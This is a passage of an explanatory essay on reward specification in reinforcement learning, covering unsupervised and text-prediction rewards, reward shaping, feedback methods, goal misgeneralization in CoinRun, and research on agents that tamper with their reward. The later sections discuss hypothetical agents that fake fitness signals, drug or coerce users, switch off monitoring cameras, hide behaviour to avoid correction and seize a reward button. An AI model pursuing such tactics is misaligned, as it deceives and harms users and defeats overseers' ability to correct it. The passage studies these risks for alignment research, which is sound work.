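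where w is the weight of its answer among all the answers, and C measures the group's agreement, from 0 if all the answers have equal weight to 1 if there is only one answer. Suppose that eight solutions give 4 four times, 13 twice, and two other answers once each. If w is simply each answer's share, C is about 0.13. An answer of 4 then earns 0.65 and an answer of 13 earns 0.77, which is an improvement, but the two stray answers earn 0.85 each. Rarity is no better a guide to truth than popularity. As the model becomes more consistent, C rises, and the reward turns back into majority voting.

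In Huang and colleagues' tests, this method averaged 38.5% across six maths benchmarks, compared with 38.1% for TTRL and 38.3% for training on true answers. The differences are small, and a final score does not show what would have happened in a longer run.

A more fundamental remedy is to take the reward from something that does not change as the model trains. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger language model to score guesses about where a solution first goes wrong. Each guess is written into the solution as a plus sign after every step before the mistake and a minus sign after the mistaken step, and its score is the log probability the larger model assigns to those signs. If the model gives the pluses after two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and the minus after the third 0.7, the score for "the first mistake is in step 3" is log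 0.9 + log 0.8 + log 0.7. The paper trains a reward model to find the placement of signs with the best score, judging several solutions together, and then uses that reward model to train other models.

This reward model was hacked less often and less severely than one trained on human labels, but it was still hacked. When the judge assessed several solutions at once, the score could become very high simply because they all had the same label, so the researchers had to correct for this. Their method prevents a model from being rewarded for agreeing with its own mistakes, but if the larger model is consistently wrong about some kind of step, the reward will be wrong too.

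A model can also check its answers instead of counting how often it gives each one. He et al. tried this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking an expression is much easier than finding one. The model wrote a solution, then judged in a separate step whether it was valid, and that judgement was the reward. The judgements became less accurate around step 200, as the model found invalid solutions that passed its own checks, but their accuracy then recovered and the model kept improving. This method worked much better than an entropy reward. It worked only because the puzzle has rules to check an answer against, and it was most reliable with a model that already followed instructions well. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also checks answers, but uses an outside tool to correct votes for popular but false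 ones.

### Rewards from text that somebody else wrote

Unlabelled text offers another way out. Nobody has marked it as right or wrong, but each passage shows what actually came next, and the model's opinion cannot change that. He and colleagues describe three rewards of this kind, all from 2025:

- Reinforcement pre-training (RPT) rewards the model for correctly predicting the next token of a text.
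- RLP has the model write out some reasoning before it predicts the next token, and rewards the reasoning for how much it improves the prediction.
- RLPT rewards predictions of whole segments instead of single tokens.

Ordinary pre-training also teaches a model to predict the next token, but RLP trains the reasoning that comes before the prediction, and that reasoning is not in the text.

A reward for predicting text can correct a confident mistake. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with Sydney 70% of the time and Canberra 30% of the time. Majority voting rewards Sydney, and at β = 1 Sydney's share rises to 86% in one round. If the model is instead rewarded 1 for a correct prediction, and 90% of the texts containing this phrase continue with Canberra and 10% with Sydney, then Canberra earns 0.9 on average and Sydney 0.1. Training can reinforce Canberra only if the model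 sometimes produces it, which it does 30% of the time.

A reward like RLP's measures how much the reasoning helped. In its simplest form, it is

r = log p(next token, given the text so far and the reasoning) − log p(next token, given only the text so far)

If a text gives Canberra as Australia's capital, and the model raises the probability of that word from 0.3 to 0.6 by recalling that Australia's parliament is not in Sydney, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If the model instead reasons that capitals are usually the largest city, and the probability falls to 0.1, the reward is about −1.1. The model is therefore penalized for confident reasoning that leads to the wrong word. This reward is similar to the information gain that worked well for curious robots, except that the gain comes from the model's own reasoning and is scored against the text.

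The two rewards also differ in how they treat disagreement between texts. A model that earns 1 for each correct guess does best by always guessing the most common continuation, so it should say Canberra every time. With a logarithmic reward, the model does best if its probabilities match the frequencies in the texts, 90% and 10%. Predictions of whole segments are harder to score because a writer can make the same point in many different words, so somebody has to decide which differences from the original matter.

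He and colleagues argue that text rewards can keep improving a model after confidence rewards have stopped doing so, because new text brings new information and the supply is effectively unlimited. They are right that new text brings new information, which a vote does not. But the only reward they tested outside the vote-and-confidence family was the Countdown check, so their paper contains no evidence on how long the gains from text would last. More text also adds less than it seems to if its writers copied mistakes from each other.

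A reward for predicting text specifies only what people tend to write, even if the model predicts perfectly. If most texts repeat a popular myth, a model earns more reward by repeating it than by correcting it. A model can predict more accurately if the context shows who is writing, since it can learn to predict a careful encyclopedia in one place and a conspiracy forum in another. Predicting the encyclopedia requires learning a good deal about what is true, but the reward does not favour the encyclopedia over the forum.

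The reward also doesn't distinguish a helpful continuation from a likely one. Suppose someone asks on a message board how to stop a dishwasher from leaking, and the next post is "Mine does that too, did you ever fix it?" A model would earn the full reward for predicting this reply and nothing for explaining how to replace the door seal.

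## What must be added before an unsupervised reward specifies a task?

Somebody has to tell an agent trained on curiosity or text prediction what people want. This may take very little information, but that information cannot come from the agent's predictions.

Suppose a robot starts midway along a corridor with a blue room at its left end and a green room at its right end. The rooms are identical except for their colour, which the robot can see, and nothing moves in either of them. The robot's owner wants it to wait in the left room.

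Swapping left and right throughout any plan for the robot gives a second plan that leads to the same experiences with the colours exchanged. The prediction errors, the information gain and the robot's control over its surroundings are the same, so a reward calculated from these quantities has the same total for both plans. If one plan ends in the left room, the other ends in the right room, so no such reward can make the left room the better choice.

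If the robot is rewarded for being in familiar states, as Berseth and colleagues' agents were, it may happen to enter the left room first and stay there as the room becomes familiar. But over many trials it would end up in the right room about as often. The owner could specify the left room with one bit of information, the word "left".

### Can the choice of sensors break the tie?

An engineer might make a curious robot prefer the left room without writing a reward for being there. Suppose an old radiator in that room clanks in a complicated pattern. A robot without a microphone cannot detect the clanking, so the two rooms are the same to it. If the engineer adds a microphone, the robot has something to learn in the left room and will go there. She could get a similar result by computing features from the camera image that keep the details of blue surfaces and discard those of green ones.

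This works only because the engineer knew which room the owner wanted. If the owner had wanted the right-hand room, adding the microphone would have been a mistake. Anything that has to change when the owner's wishes change is part of the specification, even if it is a piece of hardware. An engineer who adds a microphone for some other reason also breaks the tie, but she matches the owner's choice only by luck.

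Learning progress is a poor way to specify a task. A robot rewarded for it will stop getting reward from a radiator once it can predict the radiator, and it could leave for a noisier one elsewhere.

Choosing training data has the same effect. A developer who trains a text predictor on an encyclopedia and leaves out a conspiracy forum has expressed a preference for the encyclopedia.

### What skill discovery leaves out

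Skill discovery rewards an agent for learning behaviours that an observer can tell apart. A robot could use it to learn behaviours in advance and let its owner pick one, but the one the owner wants may be missing. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, prove that skill discovery in general leaves out some useful behaviours.

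A policy can be described by the share of its time it spends in each state, with later time discounted. If the reward depends only on the state, the policy's return is proportional to the average reward weighted by these shares. The combinations of shares that policies can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. For every state-only reward, a policy at some corner is best, and every corner is best for some reward. A complete set of skills would therefore need a policy at every corner.

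Skill discovery of this kind maximises the mutual information between the skill and the states the agent visits. This equals the average KL divergence of each skill's state distribution from the average distribution across all skills. The best solution uses only the policies whose state distributions are farthest from that average, and they are all equally far from it.

For example, suppose a workshop lies between the two rooms, and the robot has three unreliable moves that work the same way from anywhere. The table shows where each move takes the robot, and therefore where it spends its time in the long run if it always makes that move.

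| Move | Left room | Right room | Workshop | Distance from the average of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.67 bits |
| Go right | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.67 bits |
| Go to the workshop | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.47 bits |

Skill discovery uses the first two moves equally and never uses the third, because the third is too close to the average. If the owner later wants the robot in the workshop, its best learned skill puts it there 5% of the time, although 30% was possible.

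More states and actions widen the gap. With |S| states and |A| actions, there can be up to |A| to the power |S| corners, but skill discovery finds at most |S| distinct skills, except in special cases where more policies are equally far from the average. With ten states and four actions, that is at most ten skills for up to 1,048,576 corners. Asking for more skills only produces duplicates. Eysenbach and colleagues add that their analysis also applies when the agent observes features computed by a fixed neural network, so better features would not remove the limit.

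The skills are still useful as a starting point. If the robot begins by picking one at random, its average shares are 47.5%, 47.5% and 5%, and no policy is more than 0.67 bits away. If it began with the "go left" policy, the "go right" policy would be about 3.5 bits away. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the average is the best place to start when the reward could be anything and the designer wants to limit the worst case, counting both the reward lost and how far the policy has to move from its starting point.

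The proof assumes that the agent can directly change how it divides its time, in one exact step. A real agent has to learn by trial and error which actions would produce that change, so the paper describes this model of learning as idealised. The average start is also equally far from the left and right rooms, so the owner still has to choose between them.

### A task reward plus a bonus

The most direct addition is a reward for the task, with the unsupervised reward kept as an exploration bonus. Giving the robot a reward of 1 for each step in the left room breaks the tie. But the bonus may also change which policy is best.

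In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell worked out when a bonus is harmless. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the agent receives this bonus when it moves from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If the run can end, the final state needs a potential of 0. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus of any other form will change the best policy for some environment and some task reward.

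This fixes the reward scheme of the trainer who gave +1 for each step towards a goal and −0.5 for each step back. Suppose one square has a potential of 1 and the next, closer to the goal, has a potential of 2. At γ = 0.9, the step forward earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 and the step back earns 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1. The discounted total for the round trip is 0.8 − 0.9 × 1.1 = −0.19. The robot would get the same total by standing on the first square for two steps, so it gains nothing by going back and forth.

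But such a bonus cannot specify a task. If the owner gives the left room a high potential and adds no task reward, every policy earns the same total reward, so the two rooms are tied again. The potential can help the robot find the left room sooner, but only the task reward makes staying there worthwhile.

A curiosity bonus usually does not have this form. Suppose the robot earns a task reward of 1 per step in the left room, and a screen of random pictures in the right room produces 4 bits of prediction error per step. If the bonus is β times the prediction error, the robot earns more reward in front of the screen when β is above ¼. A smaller β avoids this but also weakens the incentive to explore. Learning progress is a safer bonus because it fades, so the task reward determines where the robot ends up.

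### Feedback after the agent has explored

A reward for each step in the left room is easy to program, but rewards for many other tasks are not. For those tasks, the owner can compare clips of the robot's behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues' judges did. Early comparisons are often wasted, because an untrained robot mostly twitches and one clip of twitching is rarely much better than another.

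Lee, Smith and Abbeel's *PEBBLE* (2021) deals with this by letting the agent explore first:

1. With no human feedback, the agent earns reward for reaching states that are far from those it has already visited.
2. A person compares pairs of clips from its now more varied behaviour, and a reward model learns to predict her choices.
3. The agent trains on the reward model while the comparisons continue.
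4. Whenever the reward model changes, the system uses it to recalculate the rewards for all the agent's stored experience, so that old experience remains useful.

With PEBBLE, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from 50 comparisons, where Christiano and colleagues had needed 900. Exploration does not explain the whole reduction, since PEBBLE also reuses old experience and has a more efficient learning algorithm.

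A single comparison between a clip in the blue room and a clip in the green room would be enough to specify the task. Exploring first makes it likely that both clips exist, but it does not improve the person's judgement.

A more ambitious method prepares the agent for any reward before anyone has chosen one. Touati and Ollivier introduced forward-backward representations in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021). The agent learns two functions from experience without rewards. B(s) describes a state with a short list of numbers. F(s, a, z) summarises which states the agent will visit after taking action a and then following the policy labelled z. When somebody supplies a reward r, the program calculates

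z = the average of r(s) × B(s) over the stored states

and the agent then takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If F and B are exact, this product is the action's value and the resulting policy is the best one for r.

Suppose half the stored states are in each room, with B = (1, 0) for the left room and B = (0, 1) for the right. A reward of 1 on the left and 0 on the right gives z = (0.5, 0). Turning left leads to 9 discounted steps in the left room and 1 in the right. Dividing each count by that room's share of the data, 0.5, gives F = (18, 2), so the value of turning left is 18 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 = 9. Turning right swaps the two counts, which gives a value of 1. The robot therefore turns left without further training, and it would have turned right if the owner had rewarded the other room.

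The length of the list limits which rewards z can distinguish. If B output only one number, and that number was the same for both rooms, a reward for the left room and a reward for the right would produce the same z, so the owner could not express her preference. The agent also learns nothing about states missing from its data, and someone still has to assign rewards to the stored states.

Newer versions add human data before anyone specifies a task. Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid with an extra training term that keeps its movements close to recordings of people. *BFM-Zero* (Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a real humanoid robot, which a person can direct with a reward, a pose to reach or a movement to copy. Most of the ways a humanoid can move are useless, so the recordings help, but they also specify in advance how the robot should move.

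### Expectations and expert video

Active inference, the part of Friston's work about choosing actions, specifies a task through fixed expectations like those that made the robot leave the dark cupboard. If those expectations give blue walls a probability of 80% and green walls 20%, the robot's surprise is 0.32 bits per step in the left room and 2.32 bits in the right. It goes left, as it would if its reward were log₂ p(observation).

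A designer can also do the reverse, turning a reward r(o) over a finite set of observations into expectations by making the probability of each observation o proportional to 2 to the power r(o). A reward on observations can therefore express every goal that expectations can.

Encoding preferences as expected observations puts them in the same unit as information, so the designer doesn't have to choose a weight β between the two. But the designer may not like the resulting tradeoff. Suppose a robot's preference for the left room over the right room is worth 2 bits per step. If the right room has books that teach the robot 3 bits per step, it will stay there reading until it learns less than 2 bits per step. A blue sheet of paper over the lens will also satisfy a robot's preference for seeing blue.

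Expectations can also come from videos. In *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Escontrela and colleagues trained a predictor on videos of experts doing a task, froze it, and rewarded an agent with the log probability of each new frame given the frames before it. The agent learned Atari games and simulated robot tasks without a programmed task reward. Their method, VIPER, uses nearly the same formula as an agent that avoids surprise, but its predictor is trained only on expert videos, so if every expert walks to the left room, the robot will learn to walk there too.

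The formula can still reward pausing more than moving on. Suppose that at the doorway the experts move on 90% of the time, to one of 20 equally likely views, and pause the other 10% of the time, so that the frame repeats. Each new view has a probability of 4.5%, so moving on earns ln 0.045, or about −3.1, while pausing earns ln 0.1, or about −2.3. For that step, the robot gets a higher reward for pausing, even though the experts rarely paused. Escontrela and colleagues add an exploration bonus, which makes the agent less likely to get stuck in such places.

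If no videos exist, the owner can describe the behaviour in words. The system in *ROOT* (2026) searches for a reward function that produces the behaviour a user asked for. A model that watches video of each attempt gives feedback for improving the reward function, and a separate panel scores the selected policies after the search. Without the panel, nobody could tell whether the search had found good behaviour or only behaviour that got good feedback from that model.

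### Empowering the owner

The additions so far all specify which room the owner wants. Another approach is to reward the robot for the owner's empowerment instead of its own, so that it gives her choices more effect on what happens without knowing what she will choose.

If the robot ignores a person's instructions, nothing she says affects where it goes, so her empowerment over its position is 0 bits. If it goes left when she says "left" and right when she says "right", her choice of word determines which way it goes, so her empowerment is 1 bit and the robot gets a higher reward.

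However, empowerment gives the same 1 bit to a robot that always does the opposite of what its owner says. It measures how well her words predict the result, not whether she gets the result she named. She could learn to say "right" when she means "left", but people would not call that robot obedient. Empowerment also counts every option equally. If she wants a window locked for the night, the robot may prefer to leave it unlocked because that gives her more options.

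Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). Their coding assistant learns from existing code, without human ratings. It learns to write the next stretch of code only while a language model gives that whole stretch a probability above a set threshold, then stops and lets the programmer decide. For example, if the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the probability of the whole stretch is 0.77 after three tokens and 0.23 after four. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant stops after three. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions.

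The study is small, and predictable code is only a proxy for empowerment. The proxy makes sense in programming, where finishing the routine parts leaves the programmer free to make the real decisions, but it would be less suitable in a conversation about someone's marriage, where the predictable next sentence may be the one they most need to think about.

Someone also has to decide which person the assistant should empower. In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Yang and colleagues simulated two people and an assistant in a small grid world, and found that when the assistant empowered one person, it could reduce the other's influence over what happened.

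### When each answer has a price

Most of these additions take some of a person's time. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Leike and colleagues studied how an agent should use that time. At every step, the agent chooses an action and whether to see the reward for it. It tries to maximize the sum of all rewards, seen or unseen, minus an amount c for each reward it chose to see.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 per step in the correct room and 0 in the other, it has 100 steps left, and asking subtracts 5 from its total reward. If it thinks each room is equally likely to be correct, guessing is worth 50 on average and asking is worth 100 − 5 = 95, so it should ask. If it is already 97% sure of the left room, going there is worth 97 on average and asking is still worth 95, so it should not ask. With only 8 steps left, it should not ask even if both rooms seem equally likely, because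 guessing is worth 4 and asking is worth 3. Asking is most valuable early, when the robot is unsure and can use the answer for many steps.

A robot that is 97% sure which room is right will be wrong in 3 cases out of 100, and it will then spend all its time in the wrong room without finding out. Whether that is acceptable depends on c, the penalty for asking a question, which somebody has to choose. An agent with a low c pesters its owner, as Composer did when its questions carried no penalty, and raising c makes the agent act on its guesses instead.

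*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi and colleagues, 2024) covers cases where whether the agent sees its reward depends on its surroundings. For example, the owner may be out, or a camera may cover only the corridor. A separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees each reward, and the agent's actions can affect the monitor. Rewards count even when the agent does not see them.

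If a missing reward were treated as 0 instead, a robot would gain by switching off the camera before doing anything its owner would punish, much as Composer gained from broken tool calls when Cursor discarded those calls. Counting unseen rewards removes that gain from the objective. But the agent can learn what those rewards are only if it sometimes sees them or can infer them from similar cases.

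### Does a good predictor already know what people want?

A sufficiently good predictor might make most of this work unnecessary. If the robot has learned what "the left room", "tidy" and "helpful" mean, the owner could just say what she wants. Christiano's *Unsupervised learning and AI control* describes this as a common hope among AI researchers, who expected unsupervised learning to discover the concepts people use precisely enough for people to give commands in those terms.

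Christiano advises researchers who want to keep AI under control not to count on unsupervised learning to find the concept they intend. His example is a system that recognises which scenes contain humans. If the system trains on people's labels, a better version will predict the labels more accurately, including the mistaken ones. Christiano argues that nobody knows enough about future unsupervised learning to assume that an unsupervised system would instead learn which scenes really contain humans and be right even where people are wrong. He argues that the uncertainty is worse for ideas such as "good" or "what Hugh wants". He recommends assuming only that engineers can train systems to do well on tasks for which they can give feedback.

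He thought, however, that progress in unsupervised learning should make people somewhat more optimistic, and he expected future systems to pick up the meaning of a new word quickly. He also called it a very reasonable hypothesis that systems would one day carry out instructions users gave in ordinary language.

Language models have since confirmed much of that hypothesis, because text prediction gives them a working grasp of most everyday concepts. But Christiano also expected that some methods would learn useful representations without supervision and then need supervised training to produce useful behaviour. Companies turn text predictors into assistants this way. With a text predictor, the owner can give a short instruction like "left" without explaining what a room is, but the predictor alone does not make the robot follow it.

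### Silver and Sutton's proposal

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes a way to combine a small amount of human feedback with a large amount of learning from the world.

Silver and Sutton object that in current training, experts judge an agent's actions before anyone has seen the consequences. An agent trained this way cannot discover a strategy that the experts underrate. They want grounded rewards, which come from the environment, such as exam results, energy use or the strength of a new material. People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting consequences they have experienced, such as how a cake tasted, rather than approving the recipe as an expert would.

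A single signal of this kind would not let users direct an agent towards whatever they want, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that adapts to the user:

1. The user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network selects and combines signals from the environment into one reward, for example from her heart rate, her sleep and the number of steps she takes.
3. The agent learns by trial and error to maximise that reward.
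4. The user says how satisfied she is, and the system adjusts the network so that it combines the signals better.

This is called bi-level optimisation. The upper level changes the reward to get better feedback from the user, and the lower level changes the agent's behaviour to earn more of that reward.

In the two-room example, the upper level supplies the missing bit. The owner says she is happier when the robot is on the left, and the network starts rewarding blue walls. The proposal answers the identical-rooms argument, and it takes far less of her time than scoring every step would.

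Silver and Sutton present their proposal as a sketch of one possible approach, and they leave much of it open. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post from August 2026, asks which observations should become rewards, which signal should take priority when two conflict, and how later evidence should revise what the agent learned earlier. The owner would otherwise have made these decisions herself.

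### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in roughly this way but argues that the proposed reward would make it dangerous. An agent that maximises steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. An agent could also drug the user to maximise sleep, or bribe or threaten the examiner to maximise the user's Spanish results over five years.

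Changing the reward when the user complains helps only if the system has an acceptable reward to change to. Byrnes supposes that the network chooses weights for 100 signals. If every choice of weights leads a capable agent to do something terrible, a clever method for choosing among them doesn't help. He calls the set of choices "a 100-dimensional snake pit".

Two signals are enough to show what he means. The figures are invented, and the reward is a weighted average of the two signals.

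| What the agent does | Steps signal | Sleep signal | Reward with all weight on steps | Equal weights | All weight on sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets her to run hard every day | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Gets her to take moderate walks | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Puts the tracker on a paint shaker | 10 | 0 | **10** | **5** | 0 |
| Drugs her | −1 | 10 | −1 | 4.5 | **10** |

If the agent can only suggest exercise, the upper level works well. The user finds the running exhausting, the system moves some weight from steps to sleep, and walking becomes the better plan. If the agent can also cheat, one of the last two rows earns the most reward at every weighting. The better of them always earns more than 4.7, while neither exercise plan earns more than 2.

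A signal that the agent cannot fake would change the table, so the main disagreement is over whether such signals exist. Byrnes argues that they don't, at least for an agent that can plan in the real world better than people can. He gives examples and invites anyone to write a reward function that he cannot break. The challenge is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that no good reward function exists, and Byrnes thinks one probably does.

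Silver and Sutton add in a footnote that one can also treat the user's feedback as the agent's single overall objective, and the combination of signals as a means of achieving it. On a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver gives the example of an AI that makes too many paperclips. People would show distress, and the AI would change course. Silver does not claim to have the answers and says the idea needs much more research. Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for signs of happiness could get more of them by forcing or altering the people who give them. This is the same problem as the misled supervisor, except that the agent has many more ways to affect her.

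Byrnes also rejects the hope that such an agent would absorb human values by observing people. If you see Ahmed queuing for ice cream, you learn what he wants and how he gets it, but you don't start wanting to queue unless you already like ice cream. Byrnes thinks most people do pick up some motivation from watching others, but he credits this to social drives that an AI would lack unless someone built them in. Language models are a partial exception in his view, because pre-training on human text makes them imitate what people write. An agent that learns mainly from reward isn't trained to imitate people in this way.

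### Replies to Byrnes

A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that reward hacking would hold back the technology before it became dangerous. Agents such as AlphaZero became superhuman in games, where rewards are hard to cheat. In messier work, agents that produce papers that look good and code that doesn't run would stop improving until someone solved reward hacking, and the solution might also help with safety.

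Byrnes's answer is a reward button that a person controls. For example, someone tells an AI to earn a billion dollars and presses the button only when the money is in the bank and they have had time to check how it got there. The long wait makes rewards rare, but he expects future algorithms to cope with that. He thinks the method would work commercially until the AI could seize the button. He doesn't think it would work for AI safety research, because a wrong argument can convince people to press the button. If he is right, companies could specify profitable tasks well enough to keep building stronger agents without learning how to specify tasks that are harder to check.

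Another commenter thinks ordinary human feedback would handle examples like the paint shaker, because while the agent's values are forming, it is too weak to force anyone to praise it, and its clumsy attempts would earn disapproval. This commenter instead expects trouble from how the learned goal generalises. Byrnes compares the argument about feedback to claiming that a chess program which has learned not to lose its queen will never discover a good queen sacrifice. A strong learning algorithm keeps looking for better strategies, including ones that failed when it was weaker.

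That comparison is only partly convincing. A chess program can try a queen sacrifice in millions of games without consequence, while an agent that tries to coerce its user may get only a few attempts before someone switches it off. The agent would have to work out in advance that coercion would succeed. Byrnes expects the agents Silver and Sutton describe to be able to do this, since they would plan using a model of the world.

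A third reply, which a commenter offers on Silver's behalf without endorsing, is that the sketch is incomplete but engineers will have time to improve it before any agent can do irreversible harm. Byrnes accepts that training an agent, seeing what goes wrong and correcting the reward works today and will keep working for some time. He expects this to fail when an agent can foresee the correction and hide its behaviour to avoid it. Shorter-term goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour, would reduce the danger but give up the long-term planning that is one of the proposal's main attractions.

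## Does the trained agent pursue the reward, its cause or something else?

Even if a reward were correct in every possible situation, an agent trained on it could still learn the wrong goal. For example, a robot might learn to carry toys to windows instead of to the toy box. Training changes an agent only in response to what it did in the situations it met. Two dispositions that lead to the same actions in all those situations earn the same reward, so training cannot favour one over the other.

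For example, a trainer watches a robot, presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin, and a computer records 10 points. The rubbish, the trainer's approval, the button press and the recorded number always occur together in training. Several goals would therefore fit, and they lead to different behaviour only later:

- A robot that wants rubbish in the bin keeps working when the trainer leaves.
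- A robot that wants her approval hides rubbish if she can't tell the difference.
- A robot that wants the button pressed may press it itself.
- A robot that wants the number recorded may edit the file.

### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates new levels. The agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test, the researchers put it in a random reachable place.

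The agents still dodged and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correctly specified and the agents failed to earn it, so this was not reward hacking.

Counting coins can hide this failure, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small lead may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

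Langosco and colleagues also examined what the actor-critic agents had learned. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic gave much higher values near the end, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic's value was highest just before the wall, but the actor carried on through it all 114 times it got there. The critic valued reaching the wall, while the actor moved right, so a trained agent may not have a single goal.

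In another of their experiments, agents collected keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening a chest. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so finding keys was the hard part. In tests with the ratio reversed, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. This resembles the agent that stayed on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge, except that here collecting keys earned no reward. The agents had learned to treat the keys as a goal even though the reward was correct.

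Sometimes the reward doesn't determine which goal is right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, and the training rewards would have been the same for both goals.

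More varied training helps. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze with cheese in the top right corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

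A designer can use this remedy to separate the coin from the end of the level because the reward depends only on the coin. If her own live approval produces the reward, she cannot separate approval from reward in the same way. An agent that pursues approval will earn full reward on every task, so more varied tasks will not expose it.

### Reward as a chisel

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily. He writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". For example, if a robot gets a reward for putting away rubbish, training strengthens the computations that led it to recognise rubbish, look for it and put it away.

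COACH's update rule makes this plausible, because the trainer's feedback changes the policy's parameters but isn't an input to the policy. If the robot has never pressed its own reward button, no update has made pressing it more likely. A robot that has come to value tidiness might avoid the button, since further rewards could change what it values.

CoinRun fits this account, because the agents learned habits that had led to reward and kept to them when the reward was elsewhere. But the argument does not rule out that an agent could learn to represent its reward in some other way. Many agents have a critic that predicts reward, and language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins.

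### An agent that treats its goal as a hypothesis

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider a more capable agent that learns its goal and plans how to achieve it. If people send it a large reward because they like something about the world, it has to work out what they liked. It may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this, because every reward it receives has been sent.

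Suppose a robot thinks there is a 99% chance that tidy floors earn points and a 1% chance that only the recorded number matters. Ordinary work doesn't change these odds, because both hypotheses predict the same rewards. But the robot can test them by taping a photograph of a clean floor over the camera. If the robot loses 10 points by stopping work to run the test, and a successful trick would earn 2 extra points on each of the next 1,000 steps, the expected gain is 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 points, so the test is worth doing. The robot can reject the tidy-floor hypothesis if points arrive while the floor is dirty, but otherwise it learns only that this trick failed to get a number recorded.

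The argument depends on these assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its surroundings.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and plans accordingly.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal people intended.
- A test that separates the two goals costs it little.
- If its range of actions is wide enough, some way of intervening in the reward probably exists.
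- It can probably beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

The assumption that an agent has a wide range of actions fails for simple agents, as Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out, but would be more plausible for agents with internet access. If all the assumptions hold, the result could be disastrous. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food.

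The main disagreement with Turner is whether training produces an agent that treats its goal as a hypothesis about reward. The CoinRun agent did not treat its goal this way, and ran past the coin without investigating what its rewards had been for. Cohen and colleagues' argument applies to agents that would investigate, and CoinRun is weak evidence about such agents.

### How an agent could come to want a button pressed

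Byrnes describes a third possibility in *Reward button alignment* (2025), in which the agent wants the event that comes just before the reward. The agent he considers learns a model of the world and judges its plans with a learned value function. He argues that if this agent sees a person press a button just before each reward, it will come to want the person to press the button. He compares this to giving someone a few doses of an addictive drug.

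The mechanism is credit assignment, the part of a learning algorithm that works out which earlier events deserve credit for a reward. In a simple version:

1. The agent sees the button pressed, and a reward of 10 follows at once.
2. The algorithm moves the value of seeing a press part of the way towards 10. With a learning rate of 0.3, the value is 3.0 after one press, 5.1 after two and 9.7 after ten.
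3. Value then passes back to whatever leads to a press. If the trainer presses the button 60% of the time after the robot bins some rubbish, and γ is 0.9, binning rubbish is eventually worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4.
4. The agent compares plans by their value. A plan that guarantees a press at the next step is worth 9, even if no rubbish goes in the bin.

The algorithm assigns most of the credit to the button press because the press is easy to detect and comes immediately before every reward. An abstract goal such as "be helpful" is much harder for the algorithm to pick out. Byrnes also distinguishes wanting the press from wanting reward, and compares the former to a hungry person wanting food rather than the brain signal that eating produces.

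He sets several conditions:

- The agent has to experience some presses followed by reward, since hearing about the button is not enough.
- Any other rewards, such as one for curiosity, must be much smaller or switched off.
- The agent must be able to see the press, for example on a video feed.
- It should already understand the world fairly well.
- The trainer must have a record of pressing the button when she said she would.

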